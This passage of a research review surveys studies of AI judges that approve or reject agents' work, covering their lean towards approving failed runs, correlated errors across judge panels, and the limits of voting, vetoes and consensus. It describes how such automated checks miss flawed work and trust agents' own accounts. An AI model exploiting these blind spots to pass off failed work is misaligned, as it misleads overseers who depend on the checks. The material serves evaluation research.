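The study covers more than 13 model families, and its main comparison lists 14 judge configurations. All 14 approved more runs than they should have. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the worst at catching failures, with a true negative rate (TNR) of 34% across both benchmarks. GPT-5 with thinking was the best, at 78% (71% on VisualWebArena and 86% on OSWorld).

GPT-5 outperforms Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mainly because its threshold for approval is stricter. On VisualWebArena, the two models were similarly able to tell successes from failures (d′ of about 1.5 for GPT-5 and 1.4 for Gemini), but GPT-5 was less biased toward approval (criterion of −0.20, against −0.58). It caught 16 percentage points more of the failures and approved 7 points fewer of the successes.

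Thinking was no guarantee of a strict judge. GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, reached a combined TNR of 64%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, went from 47% to only 50% on VisualWebArena when its thinking was on. (Its published OSWorld results are identical in every column with and without thinking, which may be a copying error.)

Andrade and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the question was the cause, using 28 scoring templates. The templates used verbal labels, numerical scores, lists of true-or-false statements or numbered options. They also rephrased the criteria and shuffled or reversed their order. Whatever the format, the judges' ratings clustered towards the favourable end of the scale. Judges rarely chose "uncertain" when a template offered it, even in ambiguous cases. When one template asked for confidence from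 1 to 10, 74% of the scores were in the top tenth of the range, on a benchmark where 47% of runs had succeeded.

When Gemini could choose only success or failure, without a "partial success" label, its TNR fell from 47% to 36% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 61% on OSWorld. The three-label version counts "partial success" as a rejection, so a judge with doubts can reject a run without calling it a failure. Scales with more than three levels did not meaningfully improve results further. Adding the middle label takes no extra compute, and on VisualWebArena it changed TNR more than thinking did.

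### How the trajectories and scripts affect the numbers

A benchmark's TNR depends partly on how its agents fail. Andrade and colleagues averaged the results of three judges and grouped them by run length. On OSWorld, only 2% of runs longer than 30 steps succeeded, and the judges caught 89% of the failures. Agents in those runs had often drifted far off course, for instance by opening one irrelevant application after another. Among runs of ten steps or fewer, 54% succeeded, and the judges caught just 41% of the failures, about the same as the 40% they caught in the shortest VisualWebArena runs. OSWorld's higher overall TNR is largely due to failures that are easy to see. On both benchmarks, the judges missed most short, plausible failures.

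Lenient scripts also hide some over-approval, as with the canvas print. The Black Friday answer happened to match the expected one, so an objection to it would have counted as a wrongful rejection. The reference is less certain on OSWorld, because the repairs and the check against human labels were done on VisualWebArena.

### Judges that have the right answer in front of them

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave judges a much simpler job than verifying an agent's run, which can require a lot of interpretation. Each judge received a question, a student model's solution and the correct answer, and was told to compare only the final answers. The questions came from eight sets covering maths, science and general reasoning. The 16 judges were small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each configuration produced 64,824 judgments.

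Even here the most accurate judges leaned towards approval. When the top three were limited to a ten-token verdict, 60 to 65% of their errors were acceptances of a wrong answer, even though the two student models were wrong only about 27% of the time, averaged over the eight sets. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was 89.6% accurate. Together these figures imply that it accepted nearly a quarter of wrong answers and rejected about one in twenty right ones.

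Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key rather than in the judges' verdicts. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the best judges from two model families all scored between 79% and 80%, with or without reasoning, and on a science set they all scored near 88%. Such uniform limits could arise if the software that extracted the students' answers sometimes picked the wrong option. Laddha and colleagues instead attribute the HellaSwag result to the need for common sense, but the judges only had to compare a choice with the correct one.

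The study then raised the token limit from 10 to 8,192 and asked the judges to reason before giving a verdict. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 77.5% to 86.6%. Of the 13 judges tested at both limits, eight did better on maths at the lower limit, and eight did better on general reasoning at the higher one. Qwen3-4B gained 23 points on WinoGrande, which involves working out what an ambiguous word refers to.

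The losses on maths resemble the red blanket case. Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 96% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. According to Laddha and colleagues, the judge followed the student's plausible steps and reached the student's conclusion, even though it had the right answer and the prompt told it to ignore those steps.

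Longer reasoning can also make a judge too strict. When the prompt cast Phi-4-mini as a highly critical reviewer, its accuracy fell by just over one point with quick verdicts and by 12 points with long reasoning, because the extra reasoning led it to reject correct answers. Laddha and colleagues don't separate wrongful approvals from wrongful rejections in their main comparison of token limits, so that comparison can't show whether reasoning made the judges more lenient overall.

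### Fifty answers to the same question

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a larger study of repeated sampling. It examined answers to questions rather than verdicts on someone else's work, but it is relevant to judges because many systems treat agreement among samples as a sign of confidence in both cases. The study analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person put a set of questions to two versions of a model, or to one model with two kinds of prompt, and collected 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

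GPT-4.1 was the largest model in the study and the most consistent on GPQA. An entry is one runner's 50 answers to one question, and in 77% of GPT-4.1's entries, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Overall, the two models were about equally accurate, even though GPT-4.1 was more consistent.

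Many of these errors recurred when new runners used prompts they had written themselves. For 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every runner who tried the question got strong agreement on a wrong answer. Each question had only two or three runners on average, and Ding suspects that a minority of questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Still, random noise would not produce the same confident mistake from differently worded prompts.

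Part of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders only 56% of the time. Fifty samples with the options in one fixed order could not have revealed this. The equivalent for a judge would be to vary how the work is presented instead of repeating an identical prompt.

In a simulation, stopping once the answers agreed cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without changing the error rate. The GPQA results are steadier than those on AIME. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy was 51 to 52% on GPQA in three nominally identical settings, but ranged from 24% to 36% on AIME.

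Newer models show a similar pattern. Ding put 48 of the GPQA questions to three Claude models, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested voting on the admission test for American law schools. On one test of 77 questions, GPT-5 scored 97.4% both with a single answer and with a majority vote of five, and the strongest models' few errors were identical in all five samples. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answer wrong.

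These results show that near-unanimous samples can be wrong about half the time on hard material, so a unanimous approval from one judge may be much weaker evidence than it appears. They don't measure leniency, because no answer to a science question counts as approval.

### Judges from 2026

The judges in the agent study date from 2025 or earlier. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured leniency in newer models, testing 27 judges that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They collected 1,019 new trajectories on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, from agents built on four model families. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. An answer that the agent hadn't obtained or checked through its environment counted as a failure even if it was right, so the Black Friday answer would have failed. The judges' instructions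 contained the same rule.

The judges were still lenient. They accepted failed runs that the agent had declared complete far more often than they rejected successful runs. On the 284 hardest trajectories, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about, the best judge scored below 70% and the average judge scored 52%.

The judges in the 2025 study saw the agent's actions, including any final answer, but not its reasoning. The newer judges could also read the agent's own account of what it was doing, and Sun and colleagues found that they relied on that account more than on the screenshots. The researchers considered only a few judges accurate enough to trust, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found those too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training and evaluation need. Sampling each verdict several times would multiply that cost.

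Not every recent judge is lenient. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had several models score runs with the same rubrics, which GPT-5.2 had written, so the differences in their results came from the choice of model. GPT-4o wrongly approved about a third of the flawed runs, while GPT-5 wrongly approved 3 to 6% of them and rejected 22 to 24% of the good ones.

The lean towards approval disappeared when models had to write a program to check the work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote such programs for agents' tasks, and the programs rejected 79% to 96% of flawed work (TNR) but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid work (TPR). Even the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, was far from perfect agreement with the reference. A model that reads a finished run can find a reason to call it a success, but a program applies fixed conditions, and a valid solution can fail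 them if the program's author didn't anticipate it.

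## Experiments with panels of different models

A panel can correct a mistake only if enough of its members don't make it. Models from different companies differ in their training data and methods, so they might be lenient towards different pieces of work. A vote would then catch flaws that a single model tends to miss.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, telling each student what was wrong and how to fix it. The same models then labelled every comment valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

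Most of the judges had a TPR above 96% but a TNR below 25%, meaning they caught fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, 83.8%. A judge that approved everything would have been right about 92% of the time, so the problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

A majority vote did not help. Its true negative rate (TNR) was 19.2%, so the panel still approved about four in five invalid comments. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could have caught those. Roughly another 55% drew some objections, but too few for a majority.

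Jain and colleagues propose a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges object. This raised TNR to 30.9% with a TPR of 95.5%, but they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. Letting any single judge veto a comment could have caught up to 74% of invalid comments. It could also have rejected a large share of valid ones, since the 14 judges unanimously approved only about 58% of those.

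The panel with the four-vote veto had a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of −1.1 by the signal detection formulas, compared with about 1.1 and −0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The panel of fourteen judges was therefore only slightly better than this member at telling valid comments from invalid ones, and it was considerably more lenient.

### Correcting the estimate but not the verdicts

Suppose the panel with the veto judges 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid. At the published rates, it would approve 52 of the invalid comments and reject 42 of the valid ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. But the two kinds of error almost cancel, so the panel would approve 935 comments when 925 are valid, which is a good estimate of the generator's quality.

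Jain and colleagues focused mainly on that estimate, because developers need to decide whether to switch to a new model. The worst error by any single judge was 17.6 percentage points. The majority vote's worst error was 14.8 points, partly because malformed output had left 9.7% of the verdicts missing. It fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired most of those verdicts. The veto's worst error was 2.8 points.

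Their other method models the judges' mistakes directly. Let gᵢ be the share of generator i's comments that are valid. The share that judge j approves should then be

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢ × TPRⱼ + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − TNRⱼ).

The first term covers valid comments that the judge rightly approves, and the second covers invalid ones that it wrongly approves. If we know the judge's TPR and TNR, we can solve for the generator's quality:

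gᵢ = (Pᵢⱼ − (1 − TNRⱼ)) / (TPRⱼ + TNRⱼ − 1).

The Gemini judge from the VisualWebArena example would approve 70.4% of trajectories before rounding. The formula then gives (0.704 − 0.53)/0.37, or 47%, the agent's true success rate.

This calculation is sensitive to small errors when the judge is very lenient. If TPR is 96% and TNR is 25%, the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate by almost five points. Using many judges at once makes the estimate more stable. Jain and colleagues fitted 42 unknowns (the quality of 14 generators, plus a TPR and a TNR for each of 14 judges) to the 196 approval rates from every pairing of generator and judge.

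Approval rates alone can't settle the answer, because a high rate fits a mediocre generator with lenient judges as well as a good generator with accurate ones. Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. The fitting procedure therefore also penalises departures from the values known for human-labelled generators, with the heaviest penalty on errors in TNR. One labelled generator made the regression as accurate as the best voting rule, and five reduced its error to 1.2 points. (With five generators labelled, only one is left for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. But with four or more labelled generators, even the least favourable choice of them beat the best voting rule.)

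The regression corrects a generator's overall score but doesn't identify which comments are invalid, so a student would still receive the same bad advice. It also assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every generator. Iyengar's comparison of GPT-4o and Vicuna-7B on HumanEval shows that this assumption can fail badly when generators differ widely.

### How far nine judges' errors overlap

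Kohli measured shared errors on a different task, natural language inference. Each judge read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The nine judges came from seven model families. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human labellers had chosen. None of the three labels amounts to approval, so the study does not measure leniency.

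On 1,000 items from MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the Kish formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%.

To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed. He measured each judge's pattern of mistakes within each group and simulated votes drawn independently from those patterns. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

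I would not assume that a better panel could recover all of those 22 points of accuracy. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model, so the simulation treats some items that fool most models as ordinary. When the items were split into ten difficulty groups instead of three, the share of the gap explained by difficulty rose from 6.8% to 13.5%. The answer key is also debatable where people disagree, and the judges may sometimes have shared a stricter reading of the text. On items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were unwarranted "contradiction" labels. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges' errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth 2.67 independent votes.

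Using models from different companies made little difference to how strongly the judges' errors correlated. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

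More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items and tried the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap across four datasets. A scheme that used the correlations between judges closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. On RewardBench, one of the four datasets, judges pick the better of two responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time there and the best single judge 95.5%, although a developer would need labelled examples to identify that judge.

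The number of effective votes doesn't show whether a particular new vote would help. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges assess 3,241 programs, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. The replacement had no measurable effect on the number of effective votes, but when the test result replaced a vote on the majority side, the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

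Replacing one vote can only change a 4–3 decision, and just 16% of the programs had one. The panel made 370 of its 569 errors by wider margins, where one better-informed vote could not have changed the outcome. The partial tests alone were right on 87.6% of the programs, so anyone who had them would have done better to ignore the judges. (The tests did have an advantage, because the full test suite that defined correctness included them.)

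### A panel that did better than its members

A panel can have just as few effective votes and still be more accurate than any of its judges. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had models check 12,726 product descriptions at Amazon. Each judge decided whether the text supported a stated fact, such as "colour: silver", and answered correct, incorrect or unknown. There were 21 judge configurations, from seven models with three prompts each.

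The errors of the 21 configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models, so changing the model was more useful than changing the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

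The full panel was right on 95.0% of the products and the best single configuration on 92.1%. Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on MNLI. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kohli's judges were individually less accurate, averaging about 68% compared with 88% for Scarinci and colleagues' configurations. A majority can outvote scattered mistakes when most members are right on most items, even if some of their errors overlap.

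The panel still leaned towards approval. Based on the published error counts, it accepted 3.5% of the facts that the text didn't support and rejected 1.5% of those it did support. In one case, the panel accepted the statement that a wall clock had no alarm, although the right answer was "unknown" because the clock's description never mentioned one.

However, the labelling method favours the panel. Each description came with a label from the system that generated it, and the researchers accepted that label without review whenever the panel agreed with it. The panel is therefore counted as correct on these products, 88.9% of the total, and a single judge who rightly disagreed would be counted as wrong. An expert checked 400 of these cases and overturned 3%, which suggests that the panel's true accuracy is closer to 93%. The expert found no errors in the 100 cases where all 21 configurations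 had agreed, but in Kohli's study 9% of unanimous answers were wrong.

### Unanimous approval of false claims

Many systems accept work when the judges agree and spend more effort only when they disagree. Zhou and Lin (2026) examined the danger of that policy in *JuryProbe*. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small open models then judged each claim from memory.

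A majority of the judges accepted 42.7% of the claims with altered numbers and 11.9% of those with altered names. The judges also rejected 42% of the true claims in the numbers set and 36% in the names set, so they weren't lenient overall. But they tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation between their misses of 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names.

If the judges had erred independently, the rate of unanimous false approval would equal the product of their three miss rates. Zhou and Lin compared this with the actual rate, counting only errors that GPT-4o could detect so that very obscure facts would not distort the result. All three judges approved 15.9% of the altered numbers, about three times the rate expected from independent errors, and 3.1% of the altered names, about 18 times the expected rate. Remaining differences in difficulty among the claims probably explain part of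 this excess.

Requiring all three judges to approve reduced false acceptance to 20.1% for numbers and 3.5% for names. But acceptance of true claims also fell, from 58% to 27% for numbers and from 64% to 39% for names, and the judges' ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) did not improve in either set. Three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, unanimously approved 21 of 190 scientific claims that published research contradicted, compared with 10 for the three small models.

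When Zhou and Lin gave the small judges a trusted source text for each claim, unanimous false approval fell to zero for altered numbers, altered names and scientific claims. In another test, the judges rechecked scientific claims that a majority had accepted, using less reliable texts found by a simple keyword search. False acceptance fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 60% to about 30%. A source can also distract a judge, and the panel wrongly accepted 13.8% of self-contradictory claims when given a source, compared with 1.3% without one.

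### Polling models for the answer

A panel of models can answer a question itself instead of judging finished work, and the system can treat the most popular answer as correct. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Five open models each answered every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. The paper appears to be an earlier version of the ICML 2026 paper *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

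The study compared five ways of combining the votes, including a plain majority, weighting answers by the models' stated confidence, and choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that gets more votes than the respondents predicted. The last method can find the right answer when a well-informed minority knows that most others will be wrong. No method was consistently better than a single sample, and on questions about the future none did better than chance. The study used only 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, so it could have missed gains of several points.

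The most striking failure was on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. All five models were right less than 30% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. This is partly because the exam's makers kept questions that earlier models had got wrong. Even so, Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect more votes to help here.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked models to choose A, B, C or D after reading 32 random characters, a task with no correct answer. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Shared factual knowledge can't explain that, so the models must also tend to respond to prompts in similar ways.

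### When consensus beats a trained reward model

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports the opposite result for problems whose answers can take many forms. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Qwen3-235B and three models from other companies then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the system chose a candidate whose answer matched the panel's most common answer. Liu compared this method with four reward models, which are trained to score solutions.

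| Way of choosing among the 12 candidates | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the candidates | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Four trained reward models (range) | 92.8–95.6% | 33.3–56.7% | 26.8–32.3% |
| Consensus of four different models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The consensus matched or beat every reward model on all three benchmarks. Its lead over the strongest one was not statistically significant on MATH-500 or GPQA, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The GPQA result also deserves less weight because the panel's own answers were right on only 37% of the questions, whereas GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, reached 51 to 52% in Ding's data. Something in the setup, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the models' accuracy.

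Errors by Liu's models correlated at 0.47 across families, 0.52 within a family, and 0.68 between repeated samples of one model. The cross-family correlation was higher than in Kohli's panel, so Liu's models were not unusually independent. Consensus could still work because this correlation measures only whether two models are wrong on the same problem, not whether they give the same wrong answer. On an open-ended maths problem, their wrong answers often differ.

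If five independent models are each right 40% of the time and their wrong answers are all different, the most common answer (with ties broken at random) is right 71% of the time, because two correct models are enough to win. If the same models have to approve or reject a piece of work, every wrong model gives the same verdict, and the majority is right only 32% of the time. Yes-or-no questions, such as the one an AI judge answers, are in this respect the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

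Liu gives a formula for the errors that consensus can't detect. Let p be a model's chance of solving a particular problem, and let s be the chance that a model that fails gives the most tempting wrong answer. The probability that all M models agree on that answer is

s^M × E[(1 − p)^M],

where E is the average over problems. With a yes-or-no verdict, s is 1 and the first factor gives no protection. The measured rate of unanimous error was zero on AIME and 0.4% on MATH-500, but 3% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. When the four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 and only 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

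Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models share errors even in maths. When several models got a MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This is compatible with Liu's low figure for MATH-500, because that figure counts all problems, including the great majority that at least one model solved.

Consensus works as it did in Liu's study only if the panel solves the task itself instead of reading someone else's solution, and the system can tell whether two answers match. For code, Liu ran the programs on the same inputs and counted them as matching if their outputs were identical. Programs on which the whole panel agreed passed the hidden tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the panel was split. Agents' runs on a website are harder to compare because two agents can complete the same task in different ways. Consensus also has no advantage over the strongest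 model when the panel's members differ greatly in ability.

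## Experiments in which extra judging compute did help

Extra votes did little for most judges that had to approve or reject agents' runs, but they have helped more when the judge only has to pick the better of two pieces of work. The most detailed evidence comes from LLM-as-a-Verifier, a method that Kwok and colleagues released in July 2026. The method does not train the judge.

Their main experiments used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Hidden tests determine whether the agent succeeded. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that approved more than half of the failed runs on VisualWebArena. In each prompt, it saw two trajectories for the same task and had to score each one from 1 to 20.

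### How the score works

Suppose that, on a five-point scale, a model gives one trajectory a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge reports 5, the most likely score, for both. The expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6, which shows that the model slightly prefers the first. Kwok and colleagues use the expected score and average it over repeats and criteria:

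R = (1 / CK) × Σ p(g | c, k) × φ(g),

summed over every criterion c, repeat k and score level g. Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, p is the probability that the model assigns to a score level, and φ(g) is that level's numerical value.

They measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the successful trajectory scores higher than the failed one. All three ways of adding detail or compute raised it:

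| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 repeat to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the run met every requirement of the task, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of errors.

Much of the benefit of repeating an ordinary judge came from breaking ties. With whole-number scores, Gemini tied on 26.7% of pairs after one evaluation and on 5.5% after 16. GPT-5.5 shows the same effect, with its accuracy on whole-number scores rising from 74.9% to 79.1% over 16 repeats. Its public interface doesn't provide probabilities, so the researchers also passed its written reasoning to Gemini and calculated expected scores from Gemini's probabilities. Accuracy with these expected scores was 80.1% after one evaluation and 81.2%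 after 16.

The advantage of expected scores may be smaller than it looks. The test for GPT-5.5 is whether the successful trajectory scored strictly higher, which suggests that a tie counts as a miss. If so, breaking GPT-5.5's ties by coin toss would raise its accuracy after one evaluation from 74.9% to about 80.4%, level with the accuracy of expected scores. This doesn't affect the gain from repeating Gemini's expected scores, which had no ties.

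Better comparisons also improved the agents' final results. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt and 86.5% when the judge chose among five attempts. Perfect choices would have given 92.1%, so the judge's choices gained 3.4 of a possible 9 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they produced about a quarter of the possible gain. Repetition helped most on pairs of robot videos, where eight evaluations instead of one raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.4%.

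### A pair that an ordinary judge rarely separated

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to rewrite a slow database query to run faster with exactly the same output. Two attempts produced faster queries. The successful agent let the original query run for the full five minutes and compared its output directly with the new query's.

The other agent stopped the original query twice before it finished. It then copied the database, added indexes to the copy to make the query faster, and ran the original query there. It compared that output with the new query's output on the real database. This check was unsound because the query returns only 500 rows, and an index can change which equally ranked rows are returned. The new query failed the hidden test.

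Gemini's written reasoning reliably identified this flaw but described it mildly, for example by calling the better attempt "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues had it score the pair 100 times:

| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

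The ordinary judge rarely scored the two runs differently, but when it did, it always favored the successful one. If its evaluations were independent, averaging 16 of them would put the successful run ahead about 87% of the time and produce a tie otherwise, so repetition would help a lot with choosing between these attempts. But the judge sometimes gave both runs a 5, the highest mark, and a system that accepted every run with a 5 would then have accepted the failed one too.

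### Why better ranking can leave over-approval in place

Averaging removes noise from a judge's scores but not leniency. Leniency that raises every score cancels out when two items are compared, but leniency towards only one of them still skews the result. When a system accepts or rejects a single item, both kinds affect the decision.

Suppose a correct run deserves 13 out of 20, a flawed run deserves 7, and the pass mark is 10. A judge that adds four points to every score gives them 17 and 11, so it ranks them correctly but passes both. If the judge also finds the flawed run especially convincing and gives it another seven points, the flawed run scores 18 and ranks above the correct one. Kwok and colleagues themselves note that repetition leaves bias unchanged, and they attribute its diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples.

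General leniency doesn't always cancel out completely when comparing two runs. If a judge is lenient enough to give both the maximum score, the difference between them disappears, as in the ties at 5.

Signal detection theory lets us estimate how well a lenient judge can rank correct work above flawed work. If the scores of correct and flawed work follow bell curves of equal spread, pairwise accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The Gemini judge on VisualWebArena had a d′ of about 1.2, so it should rank a successful run above a failed one about 80% of the time, even though it approved 53% of the failed runs.

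By the same formula, better ranking may do little to reduce false acceptance. The rise from 74.7% to 77.5% on Terminal-Bench corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 0.94 to 1.07. With the criterion of −0.68 from VisualWebArena, that would cut the false acceptance rate only from about 58% to 56%. The conversion is rough, partly because the paired runs on Terminal-Bench share a task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. Kwok and colleagues don't report a true negative rate (TNR) that could test this estimate.

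### The same judges on both tasks

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, by Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, tests this more directly with a small benchmark built from hard reasoning problems with known answers. In one task, the judge saw a single response and decided whether it was correct. In the other, it saw a correct and a wrong response and had to identify the correct one, given that at least one was correct. None of the judges had been specially trained for the benchmark.

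| Judge | Wrong responses rejected, one verdict | Wrong responses rejected, vote of five | Comparisons right, one verdict | Comparisons right, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 30.0% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5% | 17.5% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.5% | 42.5% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.5% | 55.0% | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 68.8% | 79.4% | 84.5% | 92.0% |

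Voting improved comparison accuracy for four of the five judges but lowered the true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong responses a judge catches, for four of the five. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's comparison accuracy by nine points, but the judge caught slightly fewer wrong responses. GPT-4o's comparisons were less accurate than chance, and voting lowered their accuracy further.

The o1-preview result is the best evidence here that voting alone can reduce over-approval. Its true negative rate (TNR) rose by more than ten points, and it approved every correct response before and after voting. The theory of majority votes predicts such a gain when a judge approves most flawed items in only a few of its samples.

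The researchers also tested a complete search system on questions with checkable answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions per question and judged them itself. If several candidates had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs. Choosing by verdicts alone solved 457 of 500 MATH problems, while choosing the most common answer solved 460. The top three candidates had an average approval of nearly 90%, so their scores barely distinguished them. Adding the pairwise comparisons raised the total to 467.

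Repeated verdicts were more useful on AIME. Choosing the most common answer solved four of the 15 questions, choosing by verdicts alone solved seven, and adding comparisons raised that to eight. On one question, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601. That solution received 98% approval, while a wrong answer that appeared 124 times received 36%, so ranking by approval found the right solution. But two other wrong answers received 76% and 52% approval, so a majority vote on each would have accepted them too.

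Comparing candidates can't reveal that all of them are wrong, either. GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts on 7.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks, and a system that always submits the best-ranked attempt would submit a failed one for each of those tasks. The judge's mistakes also matter more on harder problems. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) identifies verifier failures as the reason verifier-guided search struggles on complex or unfamiliar problems.

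### Votes and reasoning when judges rank answers

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence on voting. It tests whether judges can tell how well a response follows instructions, using 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Each instruction comes with a checklist of constraints, such as a required format or number of sentences. The judge marks each constraint as followed or violated, and the response's score is the share followed. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with reference labels, most from people and some from checking scripts. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

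| Judge and setting | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, one verdict | 0.253 | 0.284 |
| With thinking, one verdict | 0.285 | 0.422 |
| With thinking, vote of five | 0.296 | 0.484 |
| With thinking, vote of seven | 0.298 | 0.484 |
| With thinking, vote of nine | 0.294 | 0.480 |

Voting clearly helped GLM-4.6, although thinking helped it more. Five votes gave most of the gain, and nine did slightly worse than seven for both models. The gain levelled off in the same way when the judges compared whole responses without a checklist. Voting helped more than thinking in that setting, but the best correlation was only 0.304. Human annotators using the checklist reached 0.755.

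Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for followed and violated constraints instead of TNR. Each score combines the share of such cases the judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. GLM-4.6 scored 0.88 on followed constraints but only 0.53 on violated ones. About 75% of the constraints had been followed, so a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85 on followed constraints, only slightly below GLM-4.6. These F1 scores cover single verdicts only, so they can't show whether voting caught more violations.

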